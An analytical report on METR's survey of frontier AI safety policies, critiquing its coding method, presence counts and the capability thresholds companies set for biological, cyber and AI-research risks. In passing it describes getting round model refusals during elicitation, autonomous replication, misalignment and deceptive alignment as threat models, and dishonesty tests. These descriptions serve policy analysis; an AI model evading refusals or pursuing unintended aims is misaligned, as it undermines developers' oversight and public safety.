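# METR's "Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies": what the surveys found and whether codes and laws drew on them

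## Where frontier safety policies came from and why METR compared them

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, and what it will do if it finds them. "Severe" means harm on the scale of a biological attack or a crippled power grid. Companies often call their policies frameworks. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes a framework as a process for deciding when a system has reached a high-risk level of ability, which then triggers further assessment and protective measures. The stated aim is to keep severe risks at an acceptable level, but there is no agreement on what level is acceptable.

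METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems and the risk that their developers lose control of them. In August 2024 it published the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey that compares companies' frontier safety policies and identifies the provisions they share. METR has updated the survey several times, and the European Union and California have since written rules on many of the same subjects. This report also asks how much those rules drew on the survey or on the company practice it describes.

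### The if-then idea

The idea behind these policies is that a developer names in advance an ability that would make a model dangerous, then tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the developer applies safeguards it has already specified. If those safeguards aren't ready, the developer stops until they are.

METR set this out in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center. The paper used "scaling" to mean any increase in what AI systems can do, including through better tools and prompting as well as larger models, and its main worked example was biological weapons.

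A frontier safety policy starts from a threat model, a plausible way that a model could contribute to severe harm. For example, someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon today. Most people lack that expertise, but a future model might supply it by guiding a would-be terrorist through laboratory procedures in detail. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Thresholds are usually based on uplift, the extra help a model gives someone beyond the tools they would otherwise have. Anthropic's first policy, for instance, measured uplift against search engines and textbooks. By that measure, a model that only repeats what is in a textbook gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

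The next step is testing. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model may score badly on a test of weapons knowledge even though it has the knowledge, and someone may later find a prompt that gets round the refusals. Testers therefore try to bring out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They may, for example, retrain a copy of the model so that it no longer refuses.

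In METR's example, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must do two things. First, it must use safeguards such as refusals, monitoring or limits on access to ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get the model to help with a weapon. If it can't, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. Second, it must protect the model weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, from theft, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If it can't, it should secure the weights as well as it can and build no further models with that ability until its security is good enough. For some imaginable abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR thought a policy might have to commit the developer to a pause with no fixed end.

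Part of the attraction was political, because people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry could both accept a rule under which development stops only if testers find the danger. Such a rule works only if the tests are accurate, and METR acknowledged that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warnings without constant false alarms. METR also suggested an exception under which a developer might, in some scenarios, continue if it thought its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, provided that it told its staff, its board and governments that its own scaling was no longer safe.

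METR wrote that voluntary commitments would probably fall short, and it did not offer them as a replacement for law. It reworded that passage a month after publication because readers worried that it was presenting the policies as a good substitute for regulation. METR hoped that regulators would learn from the policies. It predicted that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and that third parties would then compare and criticise the policies. It expected the companies' experience to eventually feed into standards and regulation, which it said need not simply copy what the companies had written.

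### The first three policies

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page. The shared name reflects ARC Evals' influence. Anthropic's announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired the company's approach, and thanked it for its expertise, especially on testing for autonomous abilities. The policy also names Paul Christiano, the researcher whom METR credits with much of the intellectual content. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level brings stricter requirements. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it cannot meet them, and *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

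The UK government also encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted in November 2023, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). So the practice came partly from METR's proposal and probably also from companies wanting something to show at the summit.

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later in 2023. The first version grades each category of risk as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI committed to deploying only models that score medium or below with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind was third, and *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced its policy on 17 May 2024, four days before the AI summit in Seoul. That framework rests on "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a given path, and it covered autonomy, biosecurity,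 cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The three companies' policies use different labels and scales but share the if-then structure.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes the large American developers, Mistral AI, Samsung and Naver, as well as Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The commitments are voluntary. METR's first edition quotes four of them, under which each company undertook to:

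1. assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds beyond which a severe risk counts as intolerable unless the company has adequately reduced it;
3. explain how it will choose and apply measures that keep risks within those thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights;
4. lay down the process it will follow if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying the model at all.

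The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. METR left out four of them, which concern continued investment in safety work, internal responsibility, public transparency and the role of outsiders in judging a company's risks. METR also shortened the second commitment. In full, it calls on companies to define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate, and to explain how they arrived at them. METR's excerpt therefore understates how much the commitments involve people outside the company. The full text also lets companies define a threshold by a model's abilities, as the first three policies did, or by an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

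The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and this created the demand for a comparison. When METR's first edition appeared, only three signatories had published detailed policies, so the other thirteen had about half a year left and three examples to learn from. (METR mentions a fourth document, from the coding company Magic, in a footnote.) Few people seem to have known the examples well. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people paid almost no attention to what the three documents said or whether the companies were following them. METR printed excerpts from all three under shared headings. It presented these as an elaboration of the Seoul commitments and did not call them a template, but a company with a deadline could easily have used them as one.

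The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more organisations had signed by 7 February 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts four later signatories, for a total of twenty. Going by the lists of names, the four were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. Signatories had promised to publish their policies, but in December 2025 METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed twelve published policies and none from six signatories: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

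### METR's part in what it surveyed

METR was closely involved with the policies it surveyed. It had already proposed the idea, advised companies on their policies, and tested their models.

METR has described its role in originating the idea in two ways. In the December 2025 survey, it writes that it "initially introduced" the concept, while its *Careers* page makes the more modest claim that it "helped propose" it. The modest claim fits the record better, since Christiano and Anthropic also played a part. METR also gave public support when its founder, Beth Barnes, welcomed the Seoul commitments in the British government's press release.

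Because METR originated the idea of these policies, it was likely to look for common elements it already had in mind, and there are signs that it did. In 2023 METR said that a good policy needs five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. All eight headings of the 2024 survey fit within those five. Threat models correspond to limits, weight security and deployment safeguards to protections, elicitation and the timing of tests to evaluation, and halting to response. The last two headings, accountability and updating, both fall under accountability. I would not make too much of this, but some of the agreement METR found among companies may come from its choice of headings, and the survey could have missed a provision that companies shared but METR had never thought of.

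The Seoul commitments cover many of the same topics, and METR quotes the companies' policies, so readers can check its headings against the text. METR also demoted one of its favourite subjects, autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. It was ARC Evals' own research topic and one of four shared threats in the first edition, but by December 2025 METR listed it among the threats that only some policies cover.

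The advisory work raises a different worry, that METR might help a company write a provision and later count it as evidence of what the industry does on its own. METR's help with Anthropic's policy is on record. METR also offers to talk to any frontier developer that is considering a policy, and it has written example texts such as its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025). Outsiders can't easily tell how often companies accept the offer, because METR's confidentiality rules cover relationships with developers and policy work, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

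As an evaluator, METR depends on companies for access to their models. Its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was informal and under non-disclosure agreements, and in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it insisted that nobody should call that work an audit. The relationships have grown since: METR's *Updates* page lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026, along with reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR takes no funding from AI companies and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, but it does use large amounts of free model access from them. (It also has a small paid contract with the European AI Office.)

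This dependence softened comparisons in a separate project. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR admitted that the need for good working relationships affected some judgement calls, and that it tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies. The survey is less exposed because it rests on published documents that METR can read without anyone's permission. Still, ranking the policies from weak to strong would have annoyed some of the companies whose models METR wants to test. METR has never said that this is why the survey contains no ranking, and a wish to stay descriptive would explain it equally well.

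Even a neutral survey has some influence, because readers can easily treat a list of what most companies do as a list of what a company ought to do. METR addresses this in a footnote to the December 2025 edition, which calls the survey "descriptive, not prescriptive" and says that it does not represent METR's recommendations. The footnote adds that METR may have overlooked relevant provisions, and that a gap between a company's policy and a legal requirement does not necessarily mean that the company is breaking the rules. METR also says on its index page that listing a policy is not an endorsement, and it describes its example texts as illustrative only. The first edition, which companies could read as the Seoul deadline approached, had no such disclaimer. In that edition's passage on model weights, METR wrote that progressively stronger security measures "are recommended", without saying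 by whom.

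## How METR built the survey and what it counted

METR collects the frontier safety policies that companies have published, picks out provisions that the policies share, and quotes the relevant passage from each company under a common heading. Since March 2025 it has also marked each provision as present or absent in each policy, and the presence counts are the totals of those marks.

The entry on elicitation is typical. In the first edition, which METR dates to 29 August 2024, the entry opens with a one-sentence definition. METR then explains why elicitation is needed, cites research on the point, and quotes the three companies. It quotes one sentence from Google DeepMind, which wrote that it was working to equip its evaluators with state-of-the-art techniques.

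In the first edition, METR listed only themes common to the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The edition has no table marking which companies had each theme, because all three had every theme listed.

By March 2025 nine more companies had published policies, and METR changed its question to whether these policies had the components it had already found in the first three. Its table lists, for each of nine elements, which of the twelve companies have policies that contain it.

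### Marks without a coding rule

METR defines each element in a sentence, but it has not published a coding rule for how much evidence a document needs to be marked as containing that element. Researchers who classify documents often publish such a rule. METR doesn't explain how specific a passage has to be, whether an intention counts as much as a promise, or whether a second person checked the marks.

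METR doesn't seem to apply its definitions literally, so they can't serve as the rule for what counted. In March 2025 it defined the updating element as an intention to update the policy periodically, "with protocols detailing how this will be done". METR counted this element in all twelve policies, including that of Naver, the South Korean internet company, on the basis of one sentence that promises continuous updates but gives no protocol. The definition of accountability calls for both internal and external oversight, but the passage quoted for Naver describes only internal bodies: a centre where teams discuss risks, a working group and the board.

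METR also applied its definition of evaluation frequency loosely. The definition calls for "concrete timelines" on when and how often testing must happen. In December 2025, METR gave Meta credit for a passage about testing an early version of a model and testing further if the model performs well enough, although the passage set no interval. METR was probably asking something closer to whether each policy addressed the subject. That is reasonable for twelve very different documents, but it is a much less demanding standard than the definitions suggest.

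In March, METR left IBM and Samsung out of its count, classing theirs as similar documents written in response to the Seoul commitments. It counted Cohere's policy, although Cohere sells to businesses and the policy deals mainly with risks to those customers, such as malware and insecure code. There are arguments for and against including Cohere, but METR gives none. Leaving Cohere out would slightly raise the share of cells filled in the December grid, from 82% (89 of 108) to 86% (85 of 99).

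### The four editions

The November 2024 edition covers the same three policies under the same eight headings. METR replaced its quotations from Anthropic's original policy with passages from the version Anthropic published in October. It also revised the background on biological weapons. In August, METR had written that models could give detailed advice but were not substantially more helpful than a search engine. In November, it removed the comparison with search engines and cited OpenAI's finding that its o1-preview and o1-mini models could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats.

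Anthropic's new text also treated autonomous replication as a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, no longer as a trigger for stronger safeguards, so the companies' policies had less in common on this threat. METR quoted Anthropic's explanation of the change but still listed autonomous replication among the shared threats, and did not demote it until March 2025.

The March 2025 edition made the biggest changes. METR added nine policies and the table, and renamed the first element from "covered threat models" to "capability thresholds". The new name better fits the definition in its list of elements, which stayed the same. Counting threats gives a different result from counting thresholds, because METR could list some threats for all twelve companies but found thresholds in only nine policies.

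In 2024, METR used a single heading for commitments to stop deploying a model and, if necessary, to stop developing it. Since March 2025 each has had its own row, which raised the number of elements from eight to nine. The separate rows show a difference between companies that a single count would have hidden. In December, eleven policies (all except Cohere's) had at least one kind of halting condition, but only six had both.

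Two other definitions became looser. In 2024 METR described model weight security as an outline of the security needed "at different levels of AI capabilities", and it described deployment mitigations in the same way, so both definitions tied safeguards to capability levels. The March 2025 definitions require only measures that prevent unauthorised access or use, which ordinary corporate security can satisfy. METR counts Cohere and Nvidia as having weight security, although by its own count neither has capability thresholds that could trigger stronger security. On a strict reading of the 2024 wording, the count for weight security would be nine instead of eleven, and the count for deployment mitigations would also fall to nine, from twelve in December.

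The December 2025 edition keeps the same twelve companies and nine elements. METR replaced quotations where companies had rewritten their policies, and under the headings it added passages from the EU's Code of Practice and from SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. Much of the surrounding prose is older. The summary still refers to "all three policies" when it describes accountability. That phrase made some sense in March, when it ended a recap of the first edition, but the recap shifts into the present tense, so readers can easily lose track of whether a sentence is about three companies or twelve. The conclusion, also unchanged since March, states that nearly every policy describes capability thresholds, but nine of the twelve do.

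The December 2025 update is the latest edition in METR's list of its own publications, which runs to 5 November 2026. Company policies have kept changing since then. The update quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but according to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic issued version 3.0 in February 2026 and has since reached version 3.4. The December 2025 table is therefore five versions behind Anthropic's current policy.

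### The presence counts

The table below gives the counts from both editions that have them, along with the companies that lacked each element.

| Common element | March 2025 | Missing from | December 2025 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Model weight security | 11 | Naver | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | 11 | Cohere | 12 | none |
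| Halting deployment | 8 | Magic, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Halting development | 7 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Capability elicitation | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Evaluation frequency | 9 | Meta, Cohere, Nvidia | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 10 | xAI, Nvidia | 12 | none |
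| Updating the policy | 12 | none | 12 | none |
| Total | 84 of 108 | | 89 of 108 | |

The share of filled cells rose from 78% in March to 82% in December. Both figures somewhat overstate the industry's coverage, because METR drew the list of elements from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those three companies fill all 27 of their cells in both editions, which was nearly inevitable, at least in March. The other nine companies, which are a better test, filled 57 of their 81 cells (70%) in March and 62 (77%) in December.

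The same marks, added up by company, look like this:

| Company | March 2025 | December 2025 | Marks that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42, Microsoft | 9 each | 9 each | none |
| Meta | 8 | 9 | gained evaluation frequency |
| Amazon | 8 | 8 | none |
| Magic | 7 | 7 | none |
| xAI | 5 | 6 | gained halting deployment and accountability, lost evaluation frequency |
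| Naver | 5 | 5 | none |
| Nvidia | 3 | 5 | gained halting development and accountability |
| Cohere | 3 | 4 | gained deployment mitigations |

In December the top eight companies filled 69 of their 72 cells, while xAI, Naver, Nvidia and Cohere together filled 20 of 36, a gap that the average obscures. The grid can show little difference among the top eight. Microsoft and G42, for example, both have nine out of nine, so their scores don't indicate whose policy is stronger.

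Policies scored low for different reasons. METR notes that Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks emphasise domain-specific risks, while most of the others concentrate on catastrophic risk. Cohere's low score of four therefore partly reflects its policy's different purpose, and the policy could still be quite good at protecting business customers.

### Why the total rose

Most of the rise from 84 to 89 probably comes from METR reading the same texts differently, rather than from companies adding provisions to their policies.

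Seven marks changed between March and December, six of them gains and one a loss. Three were for xAI, which replaced a draft with a finished policy in that time. The other four were gains for Meta (one), Nvidia (two) and Cohere (one), and there is no sign that any of these companies had revised its policy. In its December 2025 index of policies, METR gives a "last updated" entry only for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. In December METR also still quoted Meta calling its document the first iteration and Cohere calling its own the first published version.

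So METR either missed these four passages in March or decided in December to accept weaker evidence. If it had read the policies in March as it did in December, the March total would have been 88, and the rise since then would be one mark, xAI's net gain. The count for evaluation frequency stayed at nine only because Meta gained the mark and xAI lost it.

Four marks out of 108 is a small error rate, if they are errors. But each count covers only twelve companies, so a change of one or two can alter how common a provision looks. METR counted accountability provisions at ten of the twelve companies in March and at all twelve in December. One of the two added was Nvidia, whose policy had apparently stayed the same.

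Companies also kept their marks after rewriting the passages behind them. In March, METR supported OpenAI's mark for halting deployment with a flat rule that only models scoring "medium" or below after safeguards can be deployed. The passage quoted in December describes a procedure in which an internal advisory group can find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk. The mark is the same in both editions, so a count of which policies contain an element doesn't show this kind of change, which is arguably the kind outsiders most need to hear about.

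### What the method misses

METR took its list of elements from three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a safeguard that those three lacked could not become a common element, however many other companies adopted it. If all nine newcomers had adopted one, it would be in three quarters of the policies, more than have a rule on halting development, but METR's table would have no row for it. A small real example appears in METR's separate table of threats, which records that Cohere and Nvidia both cover unlawful discrimination, though none of the first three companies lists it.

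The fixed list can also hide provisions that the leaders have. The December survey quotes incident response plans from Anthropic, Amazon, G42 and xAI, but METR files Amazon's under deployment mitigations and the other three under accountability. Incident response may well be common enough to deserve its own heading, but readers can't get a count of it from the survey.

METR was open about the design. It wrote in March that it was investigating whether the new policies had the components it had previously identified, and the table shows this. The name "common elements" is slightly misleading, because the result measures how far other companies' policies resemble those of the first three.

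Equal weighting is a more serious problem. A cell is either filled or empty, so one sentence counts as much as a detailed procedure. Anthropic and Nvidia, for example, each get one mark for halting development. In Anthropic's entry, the company commits to comparing models during training with an earlier model that needs stronger security, and to pausing training if the new model is as capable and the security isn't ready. Nvidia's entry is a single sentence that mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". It doesn't describe the mechanisms or explain when a pause would be necessary, and it isn't clearly a commitment, which METR's definition requires.

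METR also counted provisional text in full. In March it worked from a draft by xAI, which the company expected to apply to future models it was not yet developing. The draft's limits on test scores were placeholders, written as "X%" with an example in brackets, but METR still marked capability thresholds and deployment mitigations as present. Magic received the mark for evaluation frequency because it had promised to create a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models passed a certain score on a coding benchmark. Anthropic received the same mark for a testing schedule it already had.

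The elements also overlap, so a company can get two marks for one passage. Naver wrote that it should deploy AI systems only if safeguards have proven effective, and that some systems should not be deployed. METR quotes this passage under both deployment mitigations and halting deployment. Microsoft's single sentence about pausing "development and deployment" fills both halting cells. Each of these marks is defensible, but the 89 filled cells do not represent 89 separate provisions.

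Graded assessments are much less favorable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice among its peers would score only 54%, three times the median. This is compatible with METR's 82% because the two scales measure different things. A policy can address nearly every subject in the survey and still be weak on most of them.

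The best reply to these objections is that METR prints the evidence. Readers can check Nvidia's mark against the sentence it is based on, which appears a few entries below Anthropic's. Every comparison of wording in this critique uses passages that METR selected and published. A numerical score, such as two out of ten for Nvidia on halting, would be more informative than a mark, but readers would have to accept the scorer's judgement, and METR would have had to defend every grade. METR also warned in March that some policies differ substantially despite their common elements.

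The excerpts answer the complaint about strength, but only for people who read them. The March edition is 54 pages long and its presence table fits on one page, so it is easy to quote "eleven of twelve" without having seen any of the eleven passages. The excerpts also help only with checking filled cells. METR prints nothing for an empty cell, so a reader who suspects it overlooked something has to go through the company's whole policy.

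## Capability thresholds and the dangers they cover

METR found capability thresholds in nine policies, which differ in the dangers they cover and in how capable a model must be before stronger safeguards apply.

### From a threat model to a test score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger OpenAI tracks. OpenAI derives them from a threat model approved by an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development as well. For biological weapons, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

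OpenAI can't easily check that with every new model, so it looks for whatever stops novices now. Its hypothesis is that laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles, especially the tacit knowledge that experts rarely write down and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It tests models on those skills and gives each test an "indicative threshold", in most cases the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out with the model on 3 September 2026, has these results:

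| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts refusals as correct answers, because a model may refuse questions it could answer. This gives an upper bound on what the model knows. On the tacit-knowledge test, the model passes the mark only when refusals are counted this way.

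OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High after it scored above the mark on three of the four tests. That decision relies on OpenAI's judgement that laboratory skill is the bottleneck, that written questions measure it, and that the experts it recruited (twelve for the unpublished protocols) are a fair comparison. OpenAI accepts that studies with people in real laboratories could change the conclusion, and that two of the four tests may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models.

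The cutoffs for Critical are less certain. Three of the four tests are new, and OpenAI chose the cutoffs after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said it found this difficult. GPT-6 Astra stayed below all four cutoffs. OpenAI expects to revise both the tests and the cutoffs, which it can do without changing the wording of the threshold.

Anthropic relies less on fixed scores. In October 2024 it stopped using prespecified tests and began to require an affirmative case that a model is far enough below each threshold. This rule has the advantage that doubt counts in favour of stronger safeguards, but it gives outsiders less to check. In version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it still couldn't specify in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

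### Which dangers the policies cover

METR names biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the three most common threat models. Its table lists the dangers by company. The counts below group the entries in the two 2025 editions by danger. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

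| Danger | March 2025 | December 2025 | Companies in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, often with other CBRN weapons | 11 | 11 | all except Cohere |
| Cyberattacks | 9 | 10 | all except Naver and Cohere |
| Automated AI research | 6 | 6 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Misalignment or loss of control | 3 | 3 | Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 | 2 | Google DeepMind, Nvidia |
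| Autonomous replication | 2 | 1 | Magic |

Cohere covers malware and insecure code, so a generous count would have eleven companies covering cyberattacks. Automated AI research is much less common than the other two dangers, and only half the companies cover it. Meta mentions it, but as something that might strengthen a model's other abilities, not as a separate danger.

The number of companies covering manipulation is the same in both editions, although the companies changed. OpenAI dropped persuasion when it rewrote its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework. Google DeepMind also replaced its March label, "deceptive alignment", with the broader "misalignment".

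OpenAI's rewrite narrowed its list in other ways. Its model autonomy category, which had included autonomous replication, became "AI self-improvement", and its CBRN category kept only the biological and chemical parts. OpenAI moved autonomous replication and nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "Research Categories", which it studies but doesn't track with thresholds. It has since partly restored manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document written to meet legal requirements, includes manipulation among the covered risks but gives it no levels of severity. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Google DeepMind also labels its manipulation threshold exploratory.

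The count rose only for cyberattacks, probably because METR changed how it read Anthropic's policy. In December METR added cyber operations to Anthropic's entry, but noted further down that Anthropic had only marked them for investigation and might set a threshold later. Anthropic's changelog has nothing about cyberattacks for either of the 2025 revisions. If a danger under investigation counts as covered, OpenAI's research categories should count too, and the count for autonomous replication would have stayed at two. METR's table therefore mixes dangers that have thresholds with at least one that doesn't.

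### Who gets help, compared with what, to do what

Two companies can cover the same danger and still set very different thresholds for it. The thresholds for biological weapons differ in whom the model helps, the baseline the company compares that help with in METR's excerpts, and what the person has to achieve. The table paraphrases the policies as METR quoted them in December 2025, except for Anthropic's baseline, which comes from METR's March edition.

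| Company | Who gets help | Compared with | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree; at a higher threshold, moderately resourced state programmes | online resources of 2023 | create or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it; for states, substantially improve their weapons development |
| OpenAI | novices with a basic relevant background; at Critical, experts | unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | create a known biological or chemical threat; at Critical, develop a highly dangerous new one |
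| Google DeepMind | actors with low to medium resources | no generative AI | cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Microsoft (High) | people with a science or technical education, or PhD-level experts | not stated | develop and deliver a known threat, or for experts a new one |
| Amazon | anyone who isn't an expert in the subject | public research and existing tools, such as internet search | reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
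| Meta | small groups with low or moderate skill; for worse weapons, highly skilled groups | whether the model "uniquely" enables the scenario | carry out one of several scenarios, from spreading known weapons to developing new ones |

The middle column probably matters most over time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare a model with a fixed baseline, so their measure of uplift includes everything AI has added since that baseline. Amazon compares a model with whatever is public, and it is unclear from the quoted text whether that includes other companies' chatbots. If it does, a model that only matches a dangerous public chatbot gives no uplift and stays below the threshold. Meta's word "uniquely" could have the same effect.

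Comparing a model with its rivals can make sense, because withholding the model achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. But if every company does this, each can cite the others' models to justify its own release, and the danger can grow considerably without any single release crossing a threshold.

Some companies use prices to define their thresholds for cyberattacks. Magic would regard a model as dangerous if it cut an expert attacker's cost of finding a new software flaw by at least ten times. Another of its tests is whether a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Meta asks whether a model could take over a well-defended corporate network for much less than criminals charge for the service, or in a short time. These can be estimated, at least roughly. Google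 DeepMind's threshold is harder to apply because it requires "sufficient uplift" (in METR's December 2025 excerpt) to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

Companies' thresholds differ most for automated AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Anthropic's lower threshold in 2025 was the ability to fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Amazon's requires a model to replace human researchers and automate the whole process of building and deploying dangerous models. A model could cross OpenAI's threshold well before it came near Amazon's, yet METR lists both companies as covering the same danger.

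### One model under six policies

Suppose a model enables someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a known biological agent that they couldn't have made before. Under the wording METR quoted in December 2025, only OpenAI's policy makes clear which threshold, if any, the model reaches. It reaches High, because the person counts as a novice, the agent is a known threat, and the model only has to help create it. It doesn't reach Critical, which requires a highly dangerous new threat or a model that can carry out the whole production cycle without a person.

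Microsoft would call the same person medium-skilled. The example would meet Microsoft's High level only if the model also helped to deliver the weapon, which the example doesn't mention. The Critical level covers known threats only when the model enables low-skilled people to carry them out.

Anthropic's lower threshold describes this person almost exactly, but it isn't clear whether making the agent is enough to cross it. The passage METR quoted in March 2025 covers obtaining, producing "or" deploying a weapon, so making the agent is enough. The passage it quoted in December covers creating or obtaining "and" deploying one, so making the agent may not be enough. Amazon also requires both production and deployment, and the person must be able to do them reliably, so one lucky success might not count.

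Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the person's resources and the expected harm, and having a degree affects neither. The model probably crosses the threshold if the agent could cause harm on a severe scale, but it doesn't if the agent is minor.

Meta's answer is the oddest because its scenarios, read literally, omit an unskilled person with the most dangerous agent. One scenario has small groups of low or moderate skill acquiring known weapons of medium impact, which roughly fits the example. Whether the model then reaches Meta's critical level or a lower one depends on whether it uniquely enables the scenario. For high-impact agents, however, the scenarios mention only highly skilled groups. Meta would presumably treat an unskilled person with such an agent as worse, and a reviewer at the company could easily say so, but the gap still shows how much the result depends on who interprets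 the text.

### xAI's numerical criteria

xAI avoids most of these questions of wording by using numbers. In its policy as METR quoted it in December 2025, it gives two criteria for releasing a model. On an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI developed with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. On MASK, a test that compares what a model states when asked neutrally with what it states under pressure to lie, the model must be dishonest less than half the time.

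Anyone with the test questions could check these criteria, unlike those that depend on words such as "meaningful" or "severe". But they measure how a model behaves rather than what it is able to do. A model able to help with a weapon will pass if it refuses, while one without that ability will fail if it answers every question, even if all its answers are wrong. At xAI a refusal helps a model qualify for release, but in OpenAI's biology tests it counts as a sign of dangerous knowledge.

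A model's behaviour matters when people can only use the model through the company's own service, but good behaviour gives much less assurance if someone gets round the refusals or steals the weights. The bar for honesty is also very low, since a model that lied on 49% of the questions would pass.

xAI handles cyberattacks differently. There it cited outside assessments that its models were still below a human professional in offensive skill, which is a judgement about ability, though with no stated level that would change its safeguards. On a strict reading of METR's definition, xAI has no capability threshold in the quoted text, and the count would be eight policies instead of nine.

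### Thresholds reached and rewritten in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has now declared models at High or above in all three of the categories it tracks, beginning with biology in July 2025. As a precaution, it treated *ChatGPT agent* as High, while acknowledging in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The next risk was cyberattacks. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the scores of OpenAI's models on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a test system to find a hidden string, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

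On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It tightened security before settling the question. By 1 September, it had declared Astra its first model at Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal.

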